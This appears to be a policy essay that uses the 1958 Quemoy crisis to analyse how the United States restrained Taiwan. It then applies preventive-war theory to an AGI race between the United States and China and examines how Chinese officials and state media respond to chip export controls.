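On 23 August 1958 Chinese guns fired some 40,000 shells at Quemoy and began a blockade. Halperin thinks Beijing was testing whether the United States would defend the island, because nobody in Washington had clearly said that it would. American officials had wanted to warn Beijing without encouraging Chiang. They thought that if they made a firm public commitment, he might stop supplying Quemoy and wait for the US Navy to do it, or he might bomb the mainland. Their efforts to restrain Chiang therefore weakened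 their warning to Beijing, which is an example of Snyder's dilemma. This argument depends on China's motives, and Halperin had little evidence about them. The political scientist Thomas Christensen later argued that Mao wanted a crisis to rally the population behind the Great Leap Forward, his programme of forced industrialisation and collective farming. If so, a clearer warning might not have stopped him.

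On 29 August Eisenhower's government decided to escort Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy. Four days earlier it had ordered its commander on Taiwan not to tell the Nationalists what it was planning. Officials had begun to suspect that Chiang was trying to pull them into a major war.

Taipei carefully kept to the letter of its agreements but put pressure on Washington in other ways, especially by controlling information about supplies. Marshall Green, who handled the crisis from day to day at the State Department, recalls it in *Working with Dulles*. The island needed an estimated 700 tons a day, but a total of only 125 tons arrived in roughly the first two weeks. The American Joint Chiefs thought the Nationalists could land up to 1,000 tons a day in good weather. Shellfire, rough seas and a badly led navy explained part of the shortfall, but some officials suspected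 Taipei was holding back or giving them false figures.

By 28 September Taipei was reporting that only a few days of supplies remained on Quemoy. Dulles went to New York to ask Britain and France to propose, at the United Nations, a ceasefire and the neutralisation of the islands. Then the CIA learned that Quemoy had several weeks of supplies in its tunnels, and Dulles called off the meetings. If Taipei exaggerated the shortage to draw the Americans further in, it nearly pushed them into a settlement it would have hated.

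The Nationalists could also warn that Quemoy was about to fall, or that despair might drive them to make a deal with Beijing. Halperin describes this weakness as a source of strength. A dependent government can still influence its protector by threatening to collapse, if the protector cannot accept that outcome.

Chiang's most dangerous threat was to bomb the mainland. The notes of 1954 did not fully rule this out, because they made an exception for self-defence that Taipei could plausibly claim under heavy shelling. American officials replied that the United States might not come to Taipei's aid if it widened the war. They also sent howitzers and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, and Nationalist pilots used the missiles to defeat Chinese fighters without American aircraft joining the fight. Chiang did not bomb the mainland. By late September the convoys were landing enough supplies to break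 the blockade, and on 6 October Beijing announced a ceasefire.

### Plans to use nuclear weapons

Washington succeeded in restraining Chiang but did much less to limit its own commitment. In an August 1958 paper, the Joint Chiefs argued that American forces might have to begin with conventional weapons for political reasons but would eventually need atomic strikes on the mainland. The National Security Council came to assume that losing Quemoy would mean the collapse of the entire American position in the western Pacific. Halperin calls such predictions "patently absurd in retrospect". Nobody could gauge how losing the island would affect Taiwan, so officials thought it safer to assume the worst, and that assumption made extreme measures look reasonable.

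On 6 September Eisenhower authorised the Joint Chiefs to use conventional forces against a major assault but reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. His military advisers had told him that using conventional forces made sense only if nuclear weapons followed almost immediately. In an interview with the National Security Archive (2021), Halperin said that American forces in the area were trained and equipped only for nuclear war and could fight for just a few hours without nuclear weapons. He believes that only China's decision not to invade prevented a nuclear war.

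The government released a version of Halperin's full study without its most sensitive passages on nuclear weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had secretly copied the complete 691-page text in 1971 and put it online in 2017. It drew wide attention in 2021 after a New York Times report, which Ohio State University's *Risk of nuclear war over Taiwan in 1958* reproduces. The censored pages describe military leaders pressing for a nuclear first strike on China even though they expected the Soviet Union might retaliate and millions might die.

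Green remembers Eisenhower and Dulles as strongly opposed to using nuclear weapons. His account may not conflict with Halperin's, because Green was describing proposals to silence the guns shelling Quemoy, while Halperin was describing plans to stop an invasion. Green saw no evidence that China was preparing to land. The chance of nuclear war may therefore have been lower than the American plans alone suggest, but Washington did not know that when it made them.

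### The October 1958 communiqué

Beijing made its ceasefire conditional on the United States stopping its escorts of supply ships. Taipei wanted the escorts to continue, but Washington ended them because the ships no longer needed protection, and Chiang could not reverse the decision.

Dulles arrived in Taipei on 21 October to obtain a public promise not to attack the mainland. The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the drafting history. In an early draft, the Nationalist government promised that it would "never itself initiate war". After talking to Chiang, Yeh asked to change this to "general war", which would have allowed smaller attacks. Dulles refused, and the two sides dropped the phrase. He also brought a model, West Germany's 1954 promise never to use force to reunify the country.

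The final version, which the two sides issued on 23 October, said that the principal means of freeing the mainland would be political ideas and not force. The Harvard Crimson (1958) reported this as a public renunciation of force, but the word "principal" made it weaker than the German promise. In return, Chiang got a last-minute change that strengthened a sentence on the islands, which now called the defence of Quemoy and Matsu "closely related" to the defence of Taiwan "under present conditions".

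Chiang also agreed to a small cut in the Quemoy garrison in exchange for more artillery. Dulles had wanted to remove most of the troops, and told his staff that Washington could not go through such a crisis a third time. Green recalls that the drastic reduction never happened. China resumed shelling Quemoy, but only on alternate days. In 1962 Chiang again prepared to attack the mainland, and the Kennedy administration had to refuse its support and tell Beijing it had done so.

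### Cha and Pressman on restraining allies

The United States protected Western Europe through one large alliance but most of its Asian partners through separate treaties. The political scientist Victor Cha (2009) argues in *Powerplay* that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower chose this arrangement to control their allies. They feared that anti-communist dictators such as Chiang might start wars to strengthen their position at home. They also believed that one country's fall to communism would bring down others, so they could not abandon the dictators. A close two-way alliance let the much stronger partner use all its influence over the weaker one, without interference from other members.

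The treaty talks of 1954 support Cha's claim that Washington wanted control over its allies. Robertson said that the same problem had come up with South Korea, whose leader, Syngman Rhee, also wanted to reunify his country by force. But the talks do not show that the treaties were bilateral because Washington wanted control. A wider pact would have been difficult anyway, since few countries would have agreed to defend Chiang and several neighbours of Japan still distrusted Japan. The United States also joined a multilateral pact for South-East Asia in September 1954. Seven months later, Eisenhower was prepared to add Australia to the Taiwan treaty to get Chiang off the islands, which suggests he did not think control depended on a bilateral alliance. The desire for control explains the terms of the Taiwan treaty better than it explains why the wider alliance system was bilateral.

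In *Warring Friends* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Pressman argues that a stronger ally must be willing to use its strength to restrain a weaker one. He emphasises four influences on whether restraint succeeds: whether the stronger ally's leaders are united, how high the issue ranks among their security priorities, whether they can offer a substitute for the policy they oppose, and whether the other ally deceives them. Most of his cases come from American relations with Israel and Britain. For example, the United States failed to stop Israel from going to war in 1967, but kept it out of the 1991 Gulf War even though Iraq was firing missiles at Israeli cities.

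Pressman's four influences fit the events of 1958 fairly well. Washington placed a high priority on avoiding a major war, and Sidewinders and howitzers gave Chiang a substitute for bombing the mainland. American leaders were less united about how far to trust him. Dulles and Robertson did not want to admit that he might be slowing the supply effort, which made it harder to demand that he speed it up. The Soviet Union had a worse problem with deception, since Mao withheld his decisions on the shelling from Soviet leaders, according to the National Security Archive. Khrushchev still warned Eisenhower that he would treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union.

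The theory is harder to use for prediction, because an observer can easily conclude that an issue was a high priority after seeing a government use its full strength. Taiwan may also be an easy case, since Chiang could not have invaded the mainland alone even if unrestrained. The better evidence for restraint is that he did not bomb the mainland, though he could have.

### Conditions that made restraint work

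The written veto gave Washington a clear standard for judging Chiang's behaviour. He could not attack and then claim to have misunderstood, and a breach would have given the Americans a reason to stay out. The veto was weakest when the islands were under fire, because it made an exception for self-defence. It also covered only the use of force, so Chiang could still raise the stakes by reinforcing Quemoy, and the clause on troop movements did not stop him. The notes containing the veto lapsed with the treaty in 1980, and Washington has no comparable written veto over Taiwan today.

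Taipei depended on American supplies, which made it hard to refuse Washington's demands. In the 1954 talks Robertson reminded Yeh how little his government could do without American aid, and in 1958 the Nationalists needed American ships to reach Quemoy. But Washington could not cut off the garrison without causing the defeat it feared. Its best leverage came from aid it could withhold without endangering Taiwan, such as support for an attack on the mainland. Taiwan's chip industry now gives Taipei a kind of influence Chiang never had.

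Washington also needed time to restrain Taipei. Chiang could wait for an answer in September 1954 because he was not about to lose Quemoy to the shelling. The 1958 blockade lasted for weeks, long enough for the Americans to find out that his supply figures were wrong. Military planners thought conventional forces could delay an invasion until Eisenhower decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Halperin suggests that Eisenhower might have considered authorising the Joint Chiefs in advance to use them if they had told him there would be no time to ask. Automated air and missile defences could make that problem more common.

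## Would a shift in power from AI tempt states to attack first?

The American war plans of 1958 were for responding to a Chinese attack. A state starts a preventive war, by contrast, without being attacked, because it fears being weaker later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, might create that fear in Washington or Beijing if it could shift the balance of power quickly. Most researchers who have studied the question think such a war is unlikely, but several warn that leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than what it can actually do.

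### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War is destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail to reach one. A state that is growing stronger can promise its rival a fair share, but once it is strong it can take more, and no higher authority can make it keep its promise. The rival may therefore prefer to fight early, while it still has a good chance of winning.

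Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced the temptation to attack first to large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can make concessions now to compensate its rival for being weaker later, but it cannot give away more than it has. A series of small concessions may be enough if power shifts gradually, but if it shifts all at once, even giving up everything for a while may not be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

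A simple model shows when a shift in power would tempt a state to attack first. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the chance of any real war. Two states dispute something that is worth 1 to its owner in each period. The declining state would win a war now with chance p1 and a war later with chance p2, and the winner would keep the stakes for good. A benefit next period is worth d times as much as the same benefit today, where d is the discount factor. Owning the stakes forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d is 0.9. War costs the declining state c, in units of one period's stakes.

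Fighting now is therefore worth p1/(1 − d) − c. If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most everything for one period, which is worth 1. After that, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is p2/(1 − d) − c, discounted by d. Attack is the better choice when

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d) + c(1 − d)²

The left side is what the declining state loses by fighting later instead of now. The right side is the most the rising state can offer it to wait, plus the benefit of delaying the losses from war.

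| Case | p1 | p2 | c | Left side | Right side | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shift is certain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Yes |
| The shift is only 50% likely | 0.5 | 0.4 on average | 5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | No |
| The shift is certain, but allies raise the cost of war | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | No |
| Allies raise the cost, and their controls deepen the decline | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Yes |

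If China is the declining state, the last two rows describe a problem for an AI coalition. Members that promise to fight make an attack less attractive. But if they also withhold chips, they make China's future look worse, which can cancel that deterrent effect.

The model also depends on how much the declining state could lose. In the first row, war now is worth 0 to that state, which has a 50% chance of winning 10 but suffers 5 in losses from fighting. It attacks only because a later war would be worth −2, which would let the rising state take all the stakes and demand something more, such as disarmament or a change of government. If the declining state could lose only the stakes, giving way would be better than war in all four rows. A shift in power is therefore most dangerous when leaders fear for their country's independence, and much of the argument about AI is over whether they would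 have reason to fear this.

### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which they later revised for RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the RAND version's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

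The first is how large the expected shift in power is, how fast it comes and how long it lasts. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. If AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, a small lead might become permanent before anyone else could catch up.

The temptation to attack also depends on how well an attack would work. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the engineers still know how to build the model, and copies of it may be stored elsewhere. An attack that delays a rival by a few months is hardly worth a war unless the delay decides the race. An attack would achieve more if the rival had concentrated its computing power in a few places.

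The third is the harm the attacker would suffer, which could range from almost none after an untraced cyberattack to the loss of major cities in a nuclear war. The methods safest for the attacker are probably also the least effective, so a state that began with sabotage might feel pressed to go further if the sabotage failed.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including whether they fear that a stronger rival would make extreme demands without going to war. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 partly because few British leaders expected to fight the Americans. Leaders in Washington and Beijing have less reason to expect peace with each other.

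Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought war was most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expected the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark warns that government advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make them more willing to attack.

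They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI might expect to win easily, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast. Because the United States leads in frontier AI, the finding suggests that its allies should worry about an attack by the United States as well as one by China.

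Some historical evidence suggests that states rarely attack to prevent a shift in power. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, and Kennedy had an envoy sound out Moscow about the idea. The Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States accepted this shift in power even though it was large and easy to foresee, and China was then much the weaker country.

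### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to be less patient about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might secretly spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or physically damage the data centres. The threat of sabotage deters each state from racing for a monopoly.

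They claim both that states will behave this way and that governments should strengthen the arrangement because it is the safest way to develop superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the first claim into three steps, with China as the state that is behind. For the claim to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China must respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war.

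Each step is open to doubt. Chinese leaders might not believe the forecasts, or might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. They might not notice a very sudden improvement in AI in time, while slow improvement might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China would be most likely to see the danger and act on it if the change took months to years. Even then, acting would risk American retaliation, and the United States might carry on in underground data centres or spread its training over many sites.

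Delaney puts the chances of the three steps at about 70%, 60% and 60%, and multiplies them to get a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, has a chance of about 17%. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that the arrangement could fail badly in a substantial share of the cases in which states tried it.

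Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the threat is not credible because neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that governments would have no clear threshold for striking and could not know enough about a rival's progress to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake.

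Delaney replies that a threshold can deter even if it is not exact. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it faced no risk. A state could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits lay and leave time to negotiate. This would work only if the rival correctly identified the attacker and understood the message. A training run can also fail because of an ordinary fault, and a frightened government might blame its rival.

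Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is harder to answer. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had a reason to hurry. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires that each side can stop its rival's programme by striking first, which gives both a reason to act before the other's defences improve.

### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

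Fearon doubts that AGI would put a nuclear-armed country at its rival's mercy. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points to North Korea, which has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If economic size no longer decides whether a country can defend itself, even explosive growth in a rival's economy need not threaten that country's survival.

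To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads and disable them at about the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation. The defender could multiply decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its forces at random. To get around a missile shield, it could use weapons that change course unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand.

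In the worked example, this would limit what the declining state could lose and so remove the case for attacking. But Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect a country's vital interests better than marginal territory. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. He also accepts that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

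Most members of the AI coalition have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on the United States to risk nuclear war on their behalf, so they can find Fearon's argument reassuring only as far as they trust the United States to do that. A shift in power could expose them to coercion even if the American homeland stayed safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident than Fearon. They agree that preventive war faces serious obstacles. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But leaders who expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might risk nuclear war to prevent it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of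 1962. Rendall et al. think this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The Cuban example supports only part of the claim. Kennedy accepted a grave risk, but he chose a naval blockade and a bargain over the air strike that many of his advisers wanted. He also had photographs of the missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they would win.

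They also argue that unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments already in a confrontation. An AI race may therefore be more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan than to start a war by itself.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

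Recent events make it harder to assume that AI will change the balance of power only gradually. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and affected algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

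A government that learned of such weaknesses before anyone else might read its rivals' messages or forge their digital signatures, possibly without their knowledge. An advance in one field can come without warning and still matter a great deal if every government depends on that field, so the discovery also weakens one argument for calm. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side suddenly gains an overall advantage. The discovery does fit the uneven part of this prediction, because the models found weaknesses in one field and did not make the United States stronger in everything.

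This advantage looks temporary. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They and the British agency saw no immediate threat to the public. The two companies made similar discoveries separately, which suggests that others could repeat them and that a monopoly might not last long. Any advantage would be greatest before rivals replaced their older systems, so its holder would also have limited time to use it.

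The discovery does not refute Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence, though it affects one of his proposed safeguards, which is to protect nuclear communications by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. No mathematical discovery can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once. Ordinary military networks are more exposed. Chinese officials do not know which algorithms are weak, so they may have to guess how much American intelligence can read. That uncertainty could make them more cautious or persuade them that their position will be worse next year.

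### The Rideout strategy

A state that can survive a surprise has less reason to strike early. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely whoever is ahead, rather than aim to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The proposal draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

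In the worked example, Rideout's proposals would let a country counter its rival's new weapons, so it would not expect its chances in a later war to fall so far. If its data centres could survive an attack, its rival would also gain less by attacking them. Mazarr proposes something similar and would add formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a possible reason for them to cooperate anyway. In its game-theory models, shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for an agreement to limit the spread of AGI.

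Resilience is expensive. Karl Mueller, a co-author of the Rideout paper, wrote in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state must pay for most defences in advance and that duplicating facilities can slow its own progress. An attacker can also look for unprotected targets, including engineers. Much of the case for Rideout therefore depends on whether companies would accept extra cost and delay while racing each other.

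It also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that supporters of that approach might even want weaker cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and stop it with a cyberattack before resorting to missiles. A government that follows both strategies risks getting the benefits of neither.

### Data centres and factories on allied soil

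A coalition spreads its computing power and supply chain over many countries. Mueller lists redundancy among allies as one way to make an attack less useful, because a rival would have to hit several countries to have the effect that one strike might have on a single site.

Some parts of the supply chain have no duplicate, most famously Taiwan's chip plants, but also ASML's assembly halls in the Netherlands. A rival that wanted to slow the whole coalition might find it easier to damage one of these than to destroy data centres across the United States. The damage would be hard to repair, and the country attacked would have much less power to retaliate than the United States.

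Commercial data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The war had already begun, so this was not a preventive attack on AI, but hosting an American company's computers had helped to make the Emirates a target. The Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration in November but have no defence treaty with the United States.

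A rival could easily misjudge who would respond to such an attack. Suppose sabotage destroyed a data centre in the Emirates where an American company trained its most advanced model. Beijing might see a deniable blow against a country that Washington had never promised to defend, while Washington might see an attack on its own AI programme. Mueller thinks some attacks must be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, but that neither side is likely to know the threshold in advance. With a dozen or more governments involved, each with different commitments, a rival would have to guess more of these thresholds.

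Allied leaders could make the opposite mistake. A government that hosted data centres might assume that American investment guaranteed American protection, while the United States might decide it could rebuild the computers elsewhere. Firmer commitments would make both mistakes less likely, but would carry the usual risk of entrapment.

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival's AI, because it has little prospect of competing in any other way. An American lead over China could therefore prompt Russia to attack a European member such as the Netherlands, even though Russia is not the target of Dutch chip controls.

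Members could also suffer for an attack they did not choose. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to strike to keep a monopoly than to prevent one, the United States might sabotage a Chinese project that was close to catching up. An ally could refuse the use of its bases for air strikes, but it could not veto a cyberattack launched from American soil, even though China might retaliate against the ally's factories and data centres.

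## How Chinese officials and scholars see technology controls

China's leaders would have more reason to risk an early war over AI if they thought the United States and its allies wanted to hold China back permanently and could do it. They would have less reason if they saw the chip controls as a limited military precaution, something they could bargain away, or an obstacle that Chinese industry would soon overcome. In public, officials call the controls containment, meaning an attempt to stop China's rise. But the government also bargains over them, and in its plans up to 2030 it assumes that China can succeed despite them.

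### The official line

On 6 March 2023 Xi Jinping told business delegates to China's main political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". He had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public, according to *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023). His foreign minister, Qin Gang, echoed the charge, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

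Xi may have believed this, but he also had a political reason to say it. CCTV's Chinese text, *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), shows him reviewing five hard years in front of business people whose confidence he wanted to restore. He listed Western pressure alongside the pandemic and a weak economy, and did not mention chips or export controls.

In May 2025 the State Council Information Office published *China's National Security in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on national security. It accuses "anti-China forces in the West" of trying to encircle and undermine China, and complains that certain countries are strengthening their military alliances in Asia and forming small exclusive blocs. It objects to trade barriers and decoupling in a separate passage on the world economy, and does not present them and the alliances as parts of one plan.

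The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is the first since the United States and its partners imposed chip controls, as DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* points out. In the plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, according to an unofficial translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The government describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever, but also expects the changing balance of power to help China. Many researchers noticed the plan's confident tone, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind. A national plan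 is partly meant to inspire confidence, but this one does not suggest that the government thinks its chances are disappearing.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) usually objects to controls in trade-law terms. In April 2026 it accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" through the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. In June a spokesperson said that the United States used national security as a pretext, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Chinese officials accept that a state may restrict technology for its own security, but they deny that security is Washington's real motive. The white paper lists AI among the fields that China must protect, and export controls among the tools of China's Data Security Law.

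### Containment and bargaining

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted, but it also asked for talks and appealed to the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Because the threat depended on what Washington did next, it was a way of bargaining. In August, in a dispute that was not about chips, China had tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States and penalised six American organisations. The ministry called these steps "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

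The government can make accusations without giving up much, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what it believes. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Refusing chips that the United States was willing to sell slowed those companies down but gave Chinese chipmakers more customers.

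| How Beijing might read the controls | What it would then be likely to do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| As defence | Offer assurances about military uses of the technology | Dismissed the security argument as a pretext |
| As bargaining | Make threats and offers that depend on Washington's next step | Threatened countermeasures while asking for talks |
| As containment | Build its own chips whatever Washington offers | Put chips at the centre of its five-year plan, and discouraged purchases from Nvidia |

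The last two readings are compatible. Chinese leaders may believe the United States will always try to hold China back and still think they can delay or soften a particular rule. The evidence for belief in containment is weaker than the table suggests. A government that wanted its own chip industry for economic reasons would fund it anyway, and the regulator may have refused Nvidia's chips because it feared hidden surveillance features or hoped to get better chips.

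### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

The white paper's Chinese text says that others still control some of China's core technologies, but the official English version omits this. The Chinese text also promises breakthroughs in "chokehold" technologies, meaning those that foreigners could cut off, which the English version calls only "critical technologies". Officials seem to have been more willing to admit weakness to Chinese readers than to foreign ones. The admission is therefore more believable than the claims of confidence, although admitting weakness also helps to justify spending on chips.

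Not every difference between the Chinese and English versions is deliberate, and Beijing's editors did not follow any policy of hiding the word "containment" from foreigners. The website that carried the Chinese report of Xi's 2023 remarks left the containment sentence out of its English summary, but *Xi reaffirms support for private sector* (Xu, 2023), published in the state's English-language newspaper, China Daily, kept a milder version. Two years later, the newspaper's report on the white paper, *Key role of national security stressed* (Cui, 2025), used the blunter "containment" where the government's English translation had "undermine".

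### Scholars who think the controls will fail

Chinese writers often treat the controls as the latest part of a long American effort. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) begins its history with early American restrictions. China came to rely on imports after the reforms of 1979, turned back towards self-reliance after geopolitical incidents in 1999, and sped up that effort after Washington tightened its restrictions from 2018. Huang (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, sees the AI contest as a trial of national strength that goes beyond technology, so on this view a concession over one chip would not end the rivalry.

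Many of these writers also expect the controls to fail. *Why China Is Winning the Chip War* (He, 2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, argues that catching up is "only a matter of time" if China supports its makers of older chips while developing advanced ones itself. *China Trends 24*, from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, finds that the debate inside China is about how well the government's own policies work, not whether the United States can slow the country down.

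If China's leaders agree, the logic of preventive war points the other way, and they have a reason to wait.

The figures behind this confidence show rapid growth, but not that the controls caused it. Caixin Global reports that between 2018 and 2024 revenue rose by 156% in chip design and 144% in chip manufacturing. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China now has about half of the world's capacity for older types of chip. But it measures the expansion from 2014, well before the main controls, and subsidies would have produced some of it anyway. It also cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Their share can rise simply because foreign competitors cannot sell there, even if buyers end up with fewer and worse chips.

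Some industry executives have been less optimistic. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to advanced chips his company's biggest challenge. Their statements are probably more reliable than forecasts of victory, because neither man had an obvious reason to make his company look weak. But an executive who wanted more state support might stress the shortage.

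### State media and the MATCH Act

Chinese commentary on the MATCH Act in late 2026 shows how state media use true statements to make a case. The English edition of Global Times, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, published Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) and Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026). People's Daily Online followed on 4 December with *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

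All three articles report European politicians' objections to the bill. They tell European readers that Washington is overriding their sovereignty and making them bear the burden of its rivalry with China. Chen points out that Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025. Ma quotes the Dutch trade minister's complaint that the United States still lets some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies.

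Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technologies, but that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Chen gives the whole remark and adds that the EU was ready to cooperate more closely with Washington. People's Daily Online prints only the second half, which makes Šefčovič seem to reject American policy when he had objected only to how Washington was pursuing it.

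The Chinese scholars in these articles stress that the allies are divided. Xin Qiang of Fudan University says American pressure has eroded trust and made it harder for Washington to get cooperation. His remark that European governments "don't want to offend the US, but they also cannot afford to ignore China" describes reluctant partners more than a coalition about to break up. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, argues that further restrictions would push Chinese companies to overcome their remaining bottlenecks. Jian Junbo, also of Fudan, warns that a ban on servicing could leave Chinese customers unable to run machines they have already bought.

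Jian's warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls only make China stronger. Both could be true if the harm came first and the benefit later, but the articles give no timeline. English-language readers could conclude either that the controls hurt China or that they are useless, and either conclusion gives Europeans a reason to oppose the bill.

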